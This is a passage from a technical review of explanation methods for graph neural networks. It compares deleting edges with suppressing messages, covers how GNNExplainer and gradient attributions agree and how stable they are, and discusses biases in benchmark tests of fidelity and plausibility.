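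The structural path can also be hard to integrate. Suppose a node averages itself and 100 neighbours. With all gates at α, each neighbour's coefficient is α/(1 + 100α), which rises to half its final value before α reaches 0.01. This may be one reason some networks needed up to 6,400 steps to bring the completeness error below 5%, far more than integrated gradients usually need.

Each version gives a ranking of the arcs. Di Mauro and colleagues removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50%, recorded how far the score of the originally predicted class fell, and took the area under that curve. They did this for both rankings under both removals, which gives four areas per graph. Two differences summarise them:

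- $C_S$ is the area of the structural ranking minus that of the message ranking, with both scored by structural deletion.
- $C_M$ is the area of the message ranking minus that of the structural ranking, with both scored by message suppression.

If both differences are positive, each ranking does better under its own type of removal. Their sum, the interaction, is positive whenever the structural ranking does better relative to the other ranking under structural deletion than under suppression, even if the same ranking does better under both.

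The experiment used nine graph-classification datasets and GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks with two to five layers. For every combination of dataset and architecture, ten random seeds at each of the four depths gave 40 trained networks, each explained on up to 50 test graphs. There were 22 combinations. Nine used GIN and served as controls. Two others used the toxicity dataset Tox21, where the classifiers gave nearly the same answer for every molecule, so Di Mauro and colleagues left them out of the analysis. These are the other 11:

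| Dataset | Network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
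| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in each of those 10, all ten seeds agreed on the sign. In nine combinations, each ranking did better than the other under its own removal. On the nine GIN controls, the two removals gave the same results to within 0.00001, which is rounding error. The differences therefore don't come from a mistake in the code for either removal, at least in the parts that the architectures share.

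Unsurprisingly, a ranking does well on the test that resembles how it was constructed. Two groups using different tests could therefore evaluate the same two rankings on the same trained GCN and correctly report different winners.

Synth-Dist is one of the two exceptions. Its graphs contain two house-shaped patterns, and the network must decide whether they are close together or far apart. This depends on information that travels along the path between them, and GIN's accuracy rose from 62% with two layers to 100% with five. Here the message ranking won narrowly even under structural deletion, and by a wide margin under suppression. The interaction is positive, but this does not mean that each ranking won its own test.

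The results also depend on the output measured. The interaction was again positive in ten combinations when measured on the predicted class's probability instead of its score, but BA-2Motifs replaced SPMotif among them. It was positive in nine when measured on the margin over the other classes.

The counts call for some caution because the 11 combinations are not a random sample. The three with GATv2 all involve molecules, so the effect of attention can't be separated from that of the data. Before the full analysis, Di Mauro and colleagues had named only three combinations as their main test, including BA-2Motifs, which was the one without a positive interaction. They chose the class score as the main output after discarding an earlier run, but before seeing the results in the table.

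### BA-2Motifs, by depth and by edge

A BA-2Motifs graph is a random network with either a five-node house or a five-node ring attached, and the task is to tell which. The average interaction of −0.263 for the GCN has a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064, so it could be zero. Splitting it by depth gives a different impression:

| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.43 | −0.18 | −0.92 | −0.38 |

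With two layers, the pattern is the same as on the other datasets, but with four layers it is strongly reversed. Averaged over depths, the message ranking did better under both types of removal, and by a larger margin under structural deletion.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. Shared node features do not seem to explain it, because all nodes have the same features in both BA-2Motifs and BA-MultiShapes, and BA-MultiShapes has the largest positive interaction. Shared features might still be expected to give the choice of removal unusual effects, since they leave only the degree coefficients to distinguish nodes in the first layer of a GCN. The number of hops does not explain the reversal in any simple way either, since the interaction is less negative with five layers than with four.

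One contributing factor is that the results in the table come from removing single arcs, and removing the arc u→v from an undirected graph leaves v→u in place. In a GCN this also lowers the degree of v but not that of u, an asymmetry that never occurs in an undirected training graph. When Di Mauro and colleagues summed the scores of each edge's two arcs and removed whole edges, the natural unit for a molecule, the interaction on BA-2Motifs became clearly positive, at 0.332 (95% interval 0.177 to 0.488). Each ranking then performed best under its own removal in all 11 combinations, including Synth-Dist. They treat this as a descriptive check rather than a second test.

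### Where common software puts the mask

Few people deliberately choose between the two removals, because their software determines which one they use. In PyTorch Geometric, a GCN layer first computes the normalized coefficients and multiplies each message by its coefficient. The library's general message-passing code then multiplies the result by the explainer's mask, just before aggregation. GNNExplainer, as most people run it, therefore learns which messages to suppress without testing what would happen if the edge were absent from the graph.

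The same library also allows structural deletion. A GCN layer accepts a weight for every edge and uses these weights to compute the degrees, so setting a weight to 0 is the same as deleting the edge, and differentiating with respect to the weight gives the gradient for deletion. A comparison between GNNExplainer and edge gradients on a GCN can therefore mix the two kinds of removal unintentionally.

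In DGL, another widely used library, setting the same argument to 0 suppresses the message instead of deleting the edge, because the GCN layer multiplies messages by the edge weights but takes the degrees from the unweighted graph. According to the documentation, this isn't equivalent to the weighted network in Kipf and Welling's paper. A separate module normalizes the weights first, but with the standard two-sided normalization it rejects any weight of zero or below, so the gate can approach deletion but not reach it. DGL's version of GNNExplainer takes a user-written network that multiplies its messages by the mask, which again usually suppresses messages rather than deleting edges.

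Evaluation code involves the same choice. PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function removes an explanation by running the network with one minus the mask instead of deleting edges, so it scores GNNExplainer with the kind of removal GNNExplainer itself uses. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021), which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, is closer to structural deletion. It sets entries of the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are linked) to zero, and a GCN that computes its degrees from that matrix will renormalize. Scoring CF-GNNExplainer with the library's function could put it at a disadvantage.

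### GNNExplainer under both removals

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the crossed experiment with GNNExplainer, using the standard mask on the messages and a second mask that acts before normalization or attention. Both masks started from the same random seeds and ran for 100 rounds, with five restarts per graph. This time, each ranking did better than the other under its own type of removal in only four of the 11 combinations, all on molecules.

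On BA-2Motifs, the structural mask did better than the message mask under both removals, whereas the message ranking had done better with integrated gradients. On BA-MultiShapes, each mask did better under the other's removal. These reversals may be partly noise, because restarts on the same graph often gave only weakly correlated rankings. In a pilot, the rankings had still not settled after 1,600 rounds.

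There is also less reason to expect GNNExplainer's masks to match deletion fidelity than there is for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients divide up the change in output caused by removing the edges, which is close to what deletion fidelity measures. GNNExplainer's masks can leave out redundant evidence, as in the star task, so removing the edges they keep may change the output little under either definition.

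In a simpler check that avoids comparing two unstable masks, Di Mauro and colleagues scored each ranking from the standard GNNExplainer under both removals. The areas differed by more than the uncertainty in seven of the 11 combinations. Suppression gave the larger area in five of these and structural deletion in the other two, so one can't correct for the choice of removal by adding a fixed amount. On BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the larger area for the class score but the smaller one for the probability.

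### Neither removal is correct in general

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend choosing between the two removals according to the question being asked. Structural deletion shows what the network would predict if two papers did not cite each other, while message suppression shows what the information sent along that citation contributed, given everything else about the graph. When the question doesn't determine which removal to use, they recommend running both. They also recommend always reporting which removal, output, target class and unit (arc or edge) an evaluation used.

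Deleting an edge or suppressing its message can also produce inputs or internal states unlike those in training. Suppression avoids the chemically impossible molecules that deletion can create, but it can produce internal states that no graph would. Suppose every node has the feature 1 and each node averages its neighbours. The average is 1 whatever the edges are, so deleting an edge from a node with several neighbours correctly shows no effect. Suppressing one of three messages gives 2/3, because the sum is still divided by three, and the next layer never received that value in training.

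Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, turn this into a general objection to masks. A mask that multiplies messages by numbers below 1 removes information and also makes the messages smaller, and the prediction may change for either reason. They measure the scale of a layer by the average squared length of its messages. If a message that accounts for a tenth of the total squared length gets a mask value of 0.5, its squared length falls to a quarter and the scale of the layer falls by 7.5%. Even when they used the known correct explanation as the mask, the scale fell further below the intact network's with every layer.

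The shrinkage need not accumulate in every network. In a unit that computes ReLU(a − b) with a = 2 and b = 1, suppressing b raises the output from 1 to 2, so the next layer receives a larger message. The objection also does not always favour structural deletion. In a GCN, renormalization restores some of the lost scale, but in GIN the two removals are identical, so both shrink the messages equally.

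The alternative that Luo and colleagues propose is to replace a message with a random vector of the same length, or with a mixture of the two for a partly open gate:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ρ is the gate and ε the random vector. The average squared length stays the same at every value of ρ, which GraphMask's learned replacement vector does not guarantee. But one mask gives a different output on every run, so the method has to average over many runs. Like suppression, it also keeps all the coefficients fixed. A message of length zero can only be replaced with another zero, so the third edge of the averaging node would still score 0, although deleting that edge raises the output from 3 to 4.5.

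## Citation networks and molecules at depths one to five

Layerwise gradients equal layerwise occlusion in a linear network, and a learned mask follows the signs of the gradients in a network with one linear layer. Neither proof applies to the networks people train, which have ReLU units, biases, normalization and several layers. To test how far the results still hold, He and colleagues trained 120 networks: GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight datasets.

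Five of the datasets involve classifying nodes, which are papers in the citation networks Cora and Citeseer and linked university web pages in Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. The other three involve classifying whole graphs, which represent molecules in MUTAG, proteins in PROTEINS and sentences in Graph-SST2. The table gives the lowest and highest test results over the five depths, measured by accuracy for nodes and AUROC for graphs. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 50% is chance.

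| Dataset | GCN (%) | GAT (%) | GIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7–83.5 | 81.5–83.7 | 79.9–82.7 |
| Citeseer | 67.3–69.1 | 68.3–70.6 | 67.3–70.0 |
| Cornell | 37.8–48.6 | 37.8–54.1 | 43.2–48.6 |
| Texas | 32.4–45.9 | 27.0–64.9 | 24.3–40.5 |
| Wisconsin | 39.2–49.0 | 39.2–60.8 | 27.5–45.1 |
| MUTAG | 63.5–73.1 | 61.5–73.1 | 73.1–88.5 |
| PROTEINS | 55.8–70.1 | 50.0–72.6 | 59.3–75.0 |
| Graph-SST2 | 80.8–88.2 | 50.0–84.8 | 82.1–88.3 |

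Depth made almost no difference to accuracy on Cora, where the GCN reached 83.5% with one layer and 82.9% with five. The Cora results therefore show how extra layers affect the explanations, but not what happens when a task needs evidence from several hops away, as the infection task does.

Many of the networks predicted poorly. On the three web-page datasets, 39 of the 45 networks classified fewer than half of the test pages correctly. The Texas accuracies are all multiples of 1/37, so each average for that dataset is probably based on only 37 predictions. Three of the deeper GATs had an AUROC of exactly 50%, most likely because they gave every graph the same score. If so, their gradients and occlusion scores would be close to zero, and any differences between them would be rounding errors.

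Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, discard any network with a training accuracy below 70%, because they consider it meaningless to explain a network that has not learned its task. This comparison does not need such a strict rule, because whether a gradient equals an occlusion score depends on the function the network computes, not on its accuracy. But a network that has learned little may be more or less linear than one that people would use, so results from inaccurate networks are poor evidence about accurate ones.

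### When a gradient keeps its sign

Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues extends the sign rule for learned masks beyond one layer. It applies to a two-class prediction with a positive output Φ when one gate $\omega_e$ varies and the others stay fixed. The mutual information between the masked graph and the prediction is highest at $\omega_e = 1$ if $\partial\Phi/\partial\omega_e$ is positive for every gate value from 0 to 1, and at $\omega_e = 0$ if the derivative is negative throughout. This is because the part of the mutual information that depends on the gate is $\log\sigma(\Phi)$, which increases with Φ.

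The same condition also determines the sign of the occlusion score, which is the average of this gradient as the gate goes from 0 to 1 with all other gates at 1. If an edge meets the condition at that setting, its gradient, occlusion score and best mask value all indicate the same direction, though they can differ in size.

To find out how often the condition holds, He and colleagues lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the gradients changed sign. In node classification, only a small percentage of gradients changed sign, and this percentage rose slightly as the networks became more nonlinear. In graph classification, almost all of them changed sign.

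How reassuring the first result is depends on which edges the percentage counts. An average paper in Cora has about four links, so a one-layer network uses about four of the 5,429 edges for one prediction. Even if the gradients for all four changed sign, that would be less than 0.1% of the edges in the graph. He and colleagues do not specify whether they counted every edge or only those in the target's computation graph. If they counted every edge, most of the gradients were zero at all weights and could not change sign. The slight increase with depth could then partly reflect larger receptive fields. The choice matters little in graph classification, because the readout pools all the nodes and almost every edge can affect the output.

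The graph classifiers also used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's states to a standard spread. This alone can make a gradient change sign. Suppose an edge with gate ω supplies the second entry of the state (1, 2ω). A simplified normalization divides the state by its length, and the output adds up the two entries:

$$\Phi = \frac{1 + 2\omega}{\sqrt{1 + 4\omega^2}}$$

The output is 1 without the edge, 1.41 when the gate is half open and 1.34 on the intact graph. The gradient on the intact graph is −0.18, yet removing the edge lowers the output by 0.34. Layer normalization may therefore explain part of the difference between the two kinds of task, but only a comparison with and without it would show how much.

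The count also doesn't measure the size of each change. A gradient that goes from 0.001 to −0.001 counts the same as one that goes from 5 to −5.

### Why the mask can follow the gradients anyway

He and colleagues nevertheless found that GNNExplainer's masks resembled the Positive Gradients baseline, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. The cosine similarity was 0.957 for one paper in Cora and a two-layer GCN. They also found a resemblance on the graph classifiers, where the proposition's condition almost never holds.

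They attribute this to GNNExplainer's penalties, which favour sparse masks with values near 0 or 1. The optimisation may therefore still discard edges whose gradient is negative at the intact graph and keep those whose gradient is positive, even if these signs change at lower weights. Because the gates start near one half, the outcome depends on the weight at which the sign changes.

Some edges have a gradient that is positive at weight 1 but negative at low weights. As the gate on such an edge opens, the output first falls and then rises. The gate starts at one half, so it moves to 1 if the turning point is below one half, as Positive Gradients would predict, and to 0 if the turning point is above it. In most of the networks, these edges were more common than edges with the opposite signs.

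In the reverse case, the output first rises and then falls, so without penalties the gate would stop at the peak. If the peak is below one half, the gate stops at a low value that the penalties can push towards 0, which again agrees with Positive Gradients. If the peak is above one half, the mask is more likely to keep an edge that Positive Gradients drops. The percentage of sign changes therefore overstates the problem for masks, because many of them could happen at weights that the gate never passes through.

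GNNExplainer also moves all its gates together, and this turns out to help. Take a sum network with ReLU units but no biases or self-loops. Setting every gate to one half multiplies the states after k layers by $(1/2)^k$. No unit switches on or off, because no input changes sign. Each edge's gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\omega_e}\bigg|_{\text{all gates at } 1/2} = \frac{1}{2^{L-1}}\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\omega_e}\bigg|_{\text{all gates at } 1}$$

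so it has the same sign as at the intact graph. Without penalties, the first step of the optimisation would move every gate in the direction given by Positive Gradients, even if each gradient would change sign when its own gate moved alone.

Later steps have no such guarantee. In the two-layer example v – u – w, the first step starts to close the gate on v–u. As the gate on u–w opens, the gradient for v–u becomes positive, so its gate reverses direction and ends at ¾. Trained networks also have biases, and their gates start at random values around one half, so even the first step only roughly follows the rule.

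The factor $1/2^{L-1}$ makes the size penalty matter more in deeper networks. With PyTorch Geometric's default penalty of 0.005 and a masked prediction near 50%, a gate starts to open only if the edge's gradient at the intact graph exceeds 0.02 in a two-layer network and 0.16 in a five-layer one. Positive Gradients has no such threshold, so the number of weak positive edges that it keeps and the mask drops should grow with depth.

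The cosine similarity between the mask and the baseline can't be negative, because neither has negative entries, and it is seldom low. In the earlier estimate for the infection task, which assumed 60% positive gradients, a mask that treated all edges alike reached 0.77. Random scores between 0 and 1 would reach about 0.67. He and colleagues included both as reference points, and GNNExplainer's similarity is best judged by how far it exceeds them.

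### Gradients and occlusion, layer by layer

Comparing layerwise gradients with layerwise occlusion is a better test, because both scores can be negative and unrelated scores would have a similarity near zero. He and colleagues measure the average cosine similarity over all test examples and layers. They report that the equivalence they proved for linear networks carried over to the trained ones, across datasets, depths and all three architectures.

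That average includes the last layer, where the agreement may be automatic. In a sum network for node classification, nothing nonlinear follows the last round of messages, so the gradient and the occlusion score of a last-layer arc are exactly equal. The last layer makes up half of the average in a two-layer network but only a fifth in a five-layer one. With two layers, the average would be 0.9 even if the first layer had a similarity of only 0.8. The same average can therefore mean closer agreement in the earlier layers of a deep network than in those of a shallow one. First-layer arcs are the most prone to disagreement, because removing one can switch units on or off in every layer before the last. GIN lacks the automatic agreement in the last layer, even when it has only one layer, because every layer passes the sum through a small nonlinear network.

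For GCN and GAT, the result may also depend on how each method removes an edge. For the node that averages the messages 6, 3 and 0, the cosine between occlusion by deletion and gradients for message suppression is 0.63, but it is exactly 1 if both methods remove edges the same way. A low similarity for a GCN could therefore come from how the software removes edges rather than from nonlinearity.

Cosine similarity also ignores scale and depends mostly on the largest scores. If the gradients of three edges are 10, 1 and −1 and their occlusion scores are 10, −1 and 1, the similarity is 0.96, although the gradient has the wrong sign for two of the three edges. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to find the strongest edge. But the similarity doesn't show whether a gradient correctly predicts how much the output changes when an edge is removed. Testing that requires the difference between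 the two scores for each edge.

All these results are for single edges. He and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss dependencies between edges, which matter when a mask changes all its gates at once and when evidence is redundant.

### A network that is linear on average

Why should results for linear networks carry over at all? He and colleagues rely on the same assumption as in the infection task, that every ReLU unit is active independently with the same probability ρ. On average, a unit then multiplies its input by ρ. A walk through L layers passes through L − 1 ReLU units, since the last layer has none. Every walk therefore shrinks by the same factor on average, which gives

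$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi] = \rho^{L-1} \sum_{(i,j)} \tilde C^{(\ell)}(i,j)$$

Here $\tilde C^{(\ell)}(i,j)$ is the contribution of the arc i→j in layer ℓ to a linear network with the same weights. (Their corollary has the exponent L, which would fit a network with ReLU units in the last layer too. The ranking of the arcs is the same either way.)

One unit is enough to show how little this average reveals about a particular prediction. Suppose the unit receives the messages 3 and −2, so it is active and its output is 1. With ρ = ½, the three ways of scoring the messages give:

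| | Message 3 | Message −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −2 |
| Expected contribution | 1.5 | −1 |

Gradient and occlusion disagree on the first message because removing it turns the unit off, but they agree on the second because the unit stays on without it. For both messages, the expected contributions differ from the gradient and occlusion values.

If the messages are 2 and −3, the unit's input is −1 and its output is 0. Under the assumption, its expected output would be −0.5, a value that no ReLU unit can produce. The trained network and the chosen graph fully determine whether the unit is active.

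He and colleagues take the assumption from theoretical work on the loss surfaces of deep networks and on how influence spreads through graphs. It may help describe typical behaviour in that work, but it gives no reason to expect gradient and occlusion explanations to agree on an individual prediction.

A more direct explanation would be that removing a single arc seldom switches an important unit on or off. In a sum network with ReLU units, the two layerwise scores are equal whenever no unit switches as the arc's gate closes. This explanation seems plausible for a node with many neighbours, where one message is a small part of the sum, but less plausible for an atom with two bonds. Counting the units that switch would test the explanation without assuming anything about probabilities.

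### Masks that change from run to run

GNNExplainer starts from random gates, so its agreement with another method also depends on whether it agrees with itself.

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained graph neural networks to distinguish two kinds of random graph, one whose nodes have fairly similar numbers of links and one with a few highly connected hubs. Every model reached 100% accuracy. Each node's features were its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links and two other measures of local structure. GNNExplainer's importance scores for these features varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the hidden states and the random seed. The number of links often did not rank first, although theory suggests it should matter most.

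But the seed in this experiment was the one used to train the network. Two networks can both be perfectly accurate and rely on different features, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ too. Gradient-based explanations also vary with the training seed. *GRAFT* (2026) builds its feature explanations on integrated gradients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the features it selected across training seeds was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora and 0.11 for a GAT on Citeseer.

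Xu and colleagues isolated the explainer's effect by keeping the network fixed and using a test in which the right answer follows from symmetry. In 25 MUTAG molecules, two nitro groups can swap places without changing the graph, so a message-passing network can't tell them apart. Integrated gradients gave the two groups equal scores. GNNExplainer's scores for them differed by a factor of 1.67 overall and by up to 2.93, in a molecule where the groups received 3.515 and 1.198 although the network's outputs on the two corresponding subgraphs were identical to the last bit. As with the redundant pair in min(1, a + b), GNNExplainer's objective doesn't force the optimisation to give equivalent edges the same score.

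Equal scores don't guarantee a stable explanation either. When Xu and colleagues kept only the ten highest-scoring edges, integrated gradients showed just one of the two nitro groups in 6 of the 25 molecules, the same number as GNNExplainer. The cut-off fell among tied edges, so which ones appeared depended on their order in the computer's memory. In the larger Mutagenicity dataset, 93.4% of the molecules have at least one such symmetry. Showing tied groups of edges whole removes the arbitrary choice, and on MUTAG it added only 0.43 edges per explanation on average.

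However, symmetry explains very little of GNNExplainer's variation. Of the pairs of runs that produced different subgraphs, only 0.4% differed by swapping equivalent parts. Di Mauro and colleagues also kept the network fixed in the experiments where restarts gave weakly correlated rankings.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, seem to contradict this. They generated about two million explanations with eight methods and report generally high stability when a method explains the same prediction twice. They define stability as 1 minus half the distance between the two lists of edge scores, after scaling each list to length 1. This is a lenient test for masks. If two runs give every gate an unrelated random value between 0.43 and 0.57, roughly the range that GNNExplainer's settings on the infection task allow, the rankings are unrelated but the stability is about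 0.94. Even unrelated values across the whole range from 0 to 1 score about 0.65. A method can therefore score high on this measure while its rankings change from run to run, which matters to anyone who reports only the top edges.

Variation between runs also limits how well GNNExplainer can match any fixed set of scores. If two masks have a cosine similarity of c with each other and both have the similarity s with Positive Gradients, then

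$$s \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

Two runs with a similarity of 0.5 to each other can't both have a similarity above 0.87 to the same baseline. For repeated runs to all reach the 0.957 in the Cora example, they would need a similarity of at least 0.83 to each other. He and colleagues report how similarity varies across test examples in the synthetic experiments, but not across restarts on one prediction. Without that figure, a moderate similarity could mean either that the mask follows something other than the gradients or that it follows them noisily.

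## Which explanations the benchmarks favour

Two methods can agree and both be wrong about the network, so benchmarks test explanations in other ways. Some compare them with an answer the designers know in advance, such as a pattern planted in a random graph or a group of atoms that determines a molecule's label. Others need no known answer and measure how the network's output changes when they remove the explanation from the graph or keep only the explanation.

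### Two kinds of test

With a known answer, the usual score is the AUROC, which many papers on explanations call plausibility. Let a be a random node or edge from the known answer and b a random one from the rest of the graph. If $s$ is the score that the explanation gives them, then

$$P = \Pr(s_a > s_b) + \tfrac12 \Pr(s_a = s_b)$$

A perfect ranking gets 1. Random scores get about 0.5, and so does an explanation that scores everything the same.

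Tests without a known answer measure fidelity. Let R be the explanation, $\hat y$ the predicted class and $p$ its probability:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus R), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid R)$$

A good explanation should have a high Fid⁺, the removal test, and a Fid⁻, the keep-only test, close to zero. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) combined them in a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻, which is high only if an explanation does well on both.

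Some versions of Fid⁺ take the absolute value of each difference, which can raise an explanation's score for including the wrong edges. On the task of counting red and blue neighbours, removing the blue edge raised the probability of "red" from 0.88 to 0.95. An explanation that included that edge would score higher under the absolute version, although the edge is evidence against "red".

### Does fidelity favour occlusion?

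Fid⁺ is an occlusion score for a set of edges. For a single edge, it equals the edge's ordinary occlusion score if both are computed with the same output and the same kind of removal. No method can then pick a single edge with a higher Fid⁺ than the one occlusion ranks first.

Single-edge occlusion can lose its advantage when there are more edges, because it never tests combinations. For example, the output min(1, a + b) + 0.3c equals 1.3 when all three messages are 1. Occlusion and the gradient both score edges a, b and c as 0, 0 and 0.3, while integrated gradients score them as 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

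| Explanation | Methods that choose it | Fall in output if removed | Fall if nothing else is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | occlusion, gradient | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| a (or b) | integrated gradients | 0 | 0.3 |
| c and a (or b) | occlusion, gradient, learned mask | 0.3 | 0 |
| a and b | integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Occlusion scores best on the removal test when one edge is removed, but another method does better when two are removed. The learned mask in the table has a small size penalty, so it keeps just enough edges to preserve the output.

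The keep-only test also favours learned masks, because minimising GNNExplainer's cross-entropy is nearly the same as minimising Fid⁻. A benchmark that reports only Fid⁻ therefore scores these masks on something close to their own training objective. In the removal test, which method scores best on a GCN can depend on whether the test deletes edges or suppresses messages.

### When the known answer is the wrong answer

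Faber and colleagues warned in 2021 that an explanation that doesn't match a planted pattern may not be wrong. Their most relevant objections are that the graph may contain redundant evidence, the expected explanation may be trivial to find, and the network may not use the pattern at all. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues designed the datasets in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) with this critique in mind but still ran into some of the same problems.

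Redundant evidence affects the Grid dataset, where the network has to detect a 3×3 grid attached to a random graph. The random part contains no squares, so the network can answer correctly by detecting any one of the grid's four small squares. An explanation that marks exactly the four nodes of one square has a plausibility of only 0.72, because the other five grid nodes get the same importance score as the background nodes.

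A trivial explanation is one that a method could find without running the network. In BA-Shapes, a common benchmark, each node's class depends on its position in a five-node house, and the expected explanation is the whole house. All the nodes of a house are within two hops of each other, so marking the nodes closest to the target would find much of the house.

Networks that don't use the pattern are harder to spot, since their accuracy can be excellent. In the Stars dataset, the network classifies random graphs by whether they have one, two, or more than two stars attached. The networks that Longa and colleagues kept were about 99% accurate, but given the stars alone, they all predicted "more than two", even for a single star. The expected explanation is therefore not sufficient for these networks. That doesn't prove that they ignore the stars, because they sum over all nodes before classifying,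 and removing the random graph changes the size of that sum.

Another dataset, Grid-House, has one class of graphs with both a grid and a house and another class with only one of them. Explanations with higher plausibility generally had higher fidelity for graphs with both, but high plausibility went with low fidelity for graphs with only one. Longa and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to recognise one class and gave the other as a default answer. If so, no subgraph is the reason for the default answer, and a method that highlights the house reflects how the designers defined the class rather than how the network predicted it.

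### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

Early comparisons favoured gradient methods. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) found that integrated gradients were among the best methods on molecular tasks with computable answers. Gradient methods also performed best on the complex graphs in GraphFramEx (2022). Later benchmarks partly confirm these results, but the best method depends on the task and the measure.

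Longa and colleagues compared twelve explainers on eight architectures and six synthetic datasets, keeping only networks with training accuracy of about 95% or more. Besides the familiar methods, the best-performing explainers included Grad-CAM, which weights a node's final state by its gradient, and SubgraphX, which searches for connected subgraphs with high Shapley values. GraphConv, one of the architectures, sums the neighbours' states and gives the node's own state separate weights.

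| | Graph classification | Node classification |
|---|---|---|
| Best single pair, plausibility | edge gradients on GraphConv | Grad-CAM on GraphSAGE |
| Best single pair, fidelity | integrated gradients for edges on GraphConv | GNNExplainer on GIN |
| Best average over architectures, both measures | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer |

SubgraphX comes closest to occlusion, since it runs the network with parts of the graph missing. The comparison did not include occlusion of single edges.

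GNNExplainer's lead in fidelity on node classification comes from the keep-only test alone. Longa and colleagues left out the removal test for node classification because removing an explanation can remove the node whose class it explains. They note that relying on the keep-only test favours larger explanations. It also favours GNNExplainer, which is trained to pass that test, though GNNExplainer had the best average plausibility as well. Gradient methods as a group still ranked above methods that perturb the graph, partly because PGExplainer, which also learns a mask, did very badly.

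These results are ranks, so they don't show how large the differences were. The ranking also uses only the class that each pair of network and explainer explains best. The fidelity scores depend on how far apart the nodes' scores are, as well as their order, because Longa and colleagues rescaled each explanation to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over 99 thresholds. If one method scores three nodes 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and another scores them 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the order is the same. But the second explanation contains only one node at most thresholds, which worsens its result on the keep-only test.

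Architecture made a large difference. In graph classification, GCNs were the easiest to explain and GINs the hardest. Longa and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers developed most explainers on GCNs. In node classification, however, explanations of GINs had the highest fidelity, so GINs aren't inherently hard to explain.

The design can't show whether depth makes a network harder to explain, because each network had the simplest configuration that reached the required accuracy, so depth varied along with architecture. On Grid-House, the GIN was harder to explain than the GCN, although it had only two message-passing layers and the GCN had four. The best hint that distance has an effect is that Chebyshev networks, in which a single layer reaches several hops, were the hardest to explain in node classification. Longa and colleagues attribute this to the networks' wider receptive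 field.

### Fifty thousand molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, used real chemical structures instead of planted patterns. They took 50,000 molecules from the drug database ChEMBL and defined seven yes-or-no tasks. Five test for boron, phosphorus, halogens, indoles (pairs of fused rings) and PAINS, a list of structures that tend to give false positives in drug screening. The other two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

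If a molecule contains the pattern, the location score is the AUROC of the explanation. If nothing in the molecule deserves special attention, for example because it contains no boron, the explanation should be even. It then gets a null score of 1 if none of its values are statistical outliers and 0 otherwise. These are the averages for GIN, the most accurate network:

| Method | Atoms: null | Atoms: location | Bonds: null | Bonds: location |
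|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Saliency uses the gradient without multiplying it by the input. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. The gradient methods in the table located the right atoms far better than the learned masks, which were close to chance. The gap was smaller for bonds, where every method did poorly. The sampled Shapley values, the only scores here that come directly from removing inputs, were nearly as good as integrated gradients at locating the right parts of the molecule.

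Proszewska and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the null and location scores, which puts GNNExplainer first for bonds. The location score alone is a better guide, because explanations that contain no information can score well on the average. Giving every atom the same score would earn a null score of 1 and a location score of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. None of the tested methods did that well on GIN, where the best averages were 0.67 for atoms and 0.54 for bonds.

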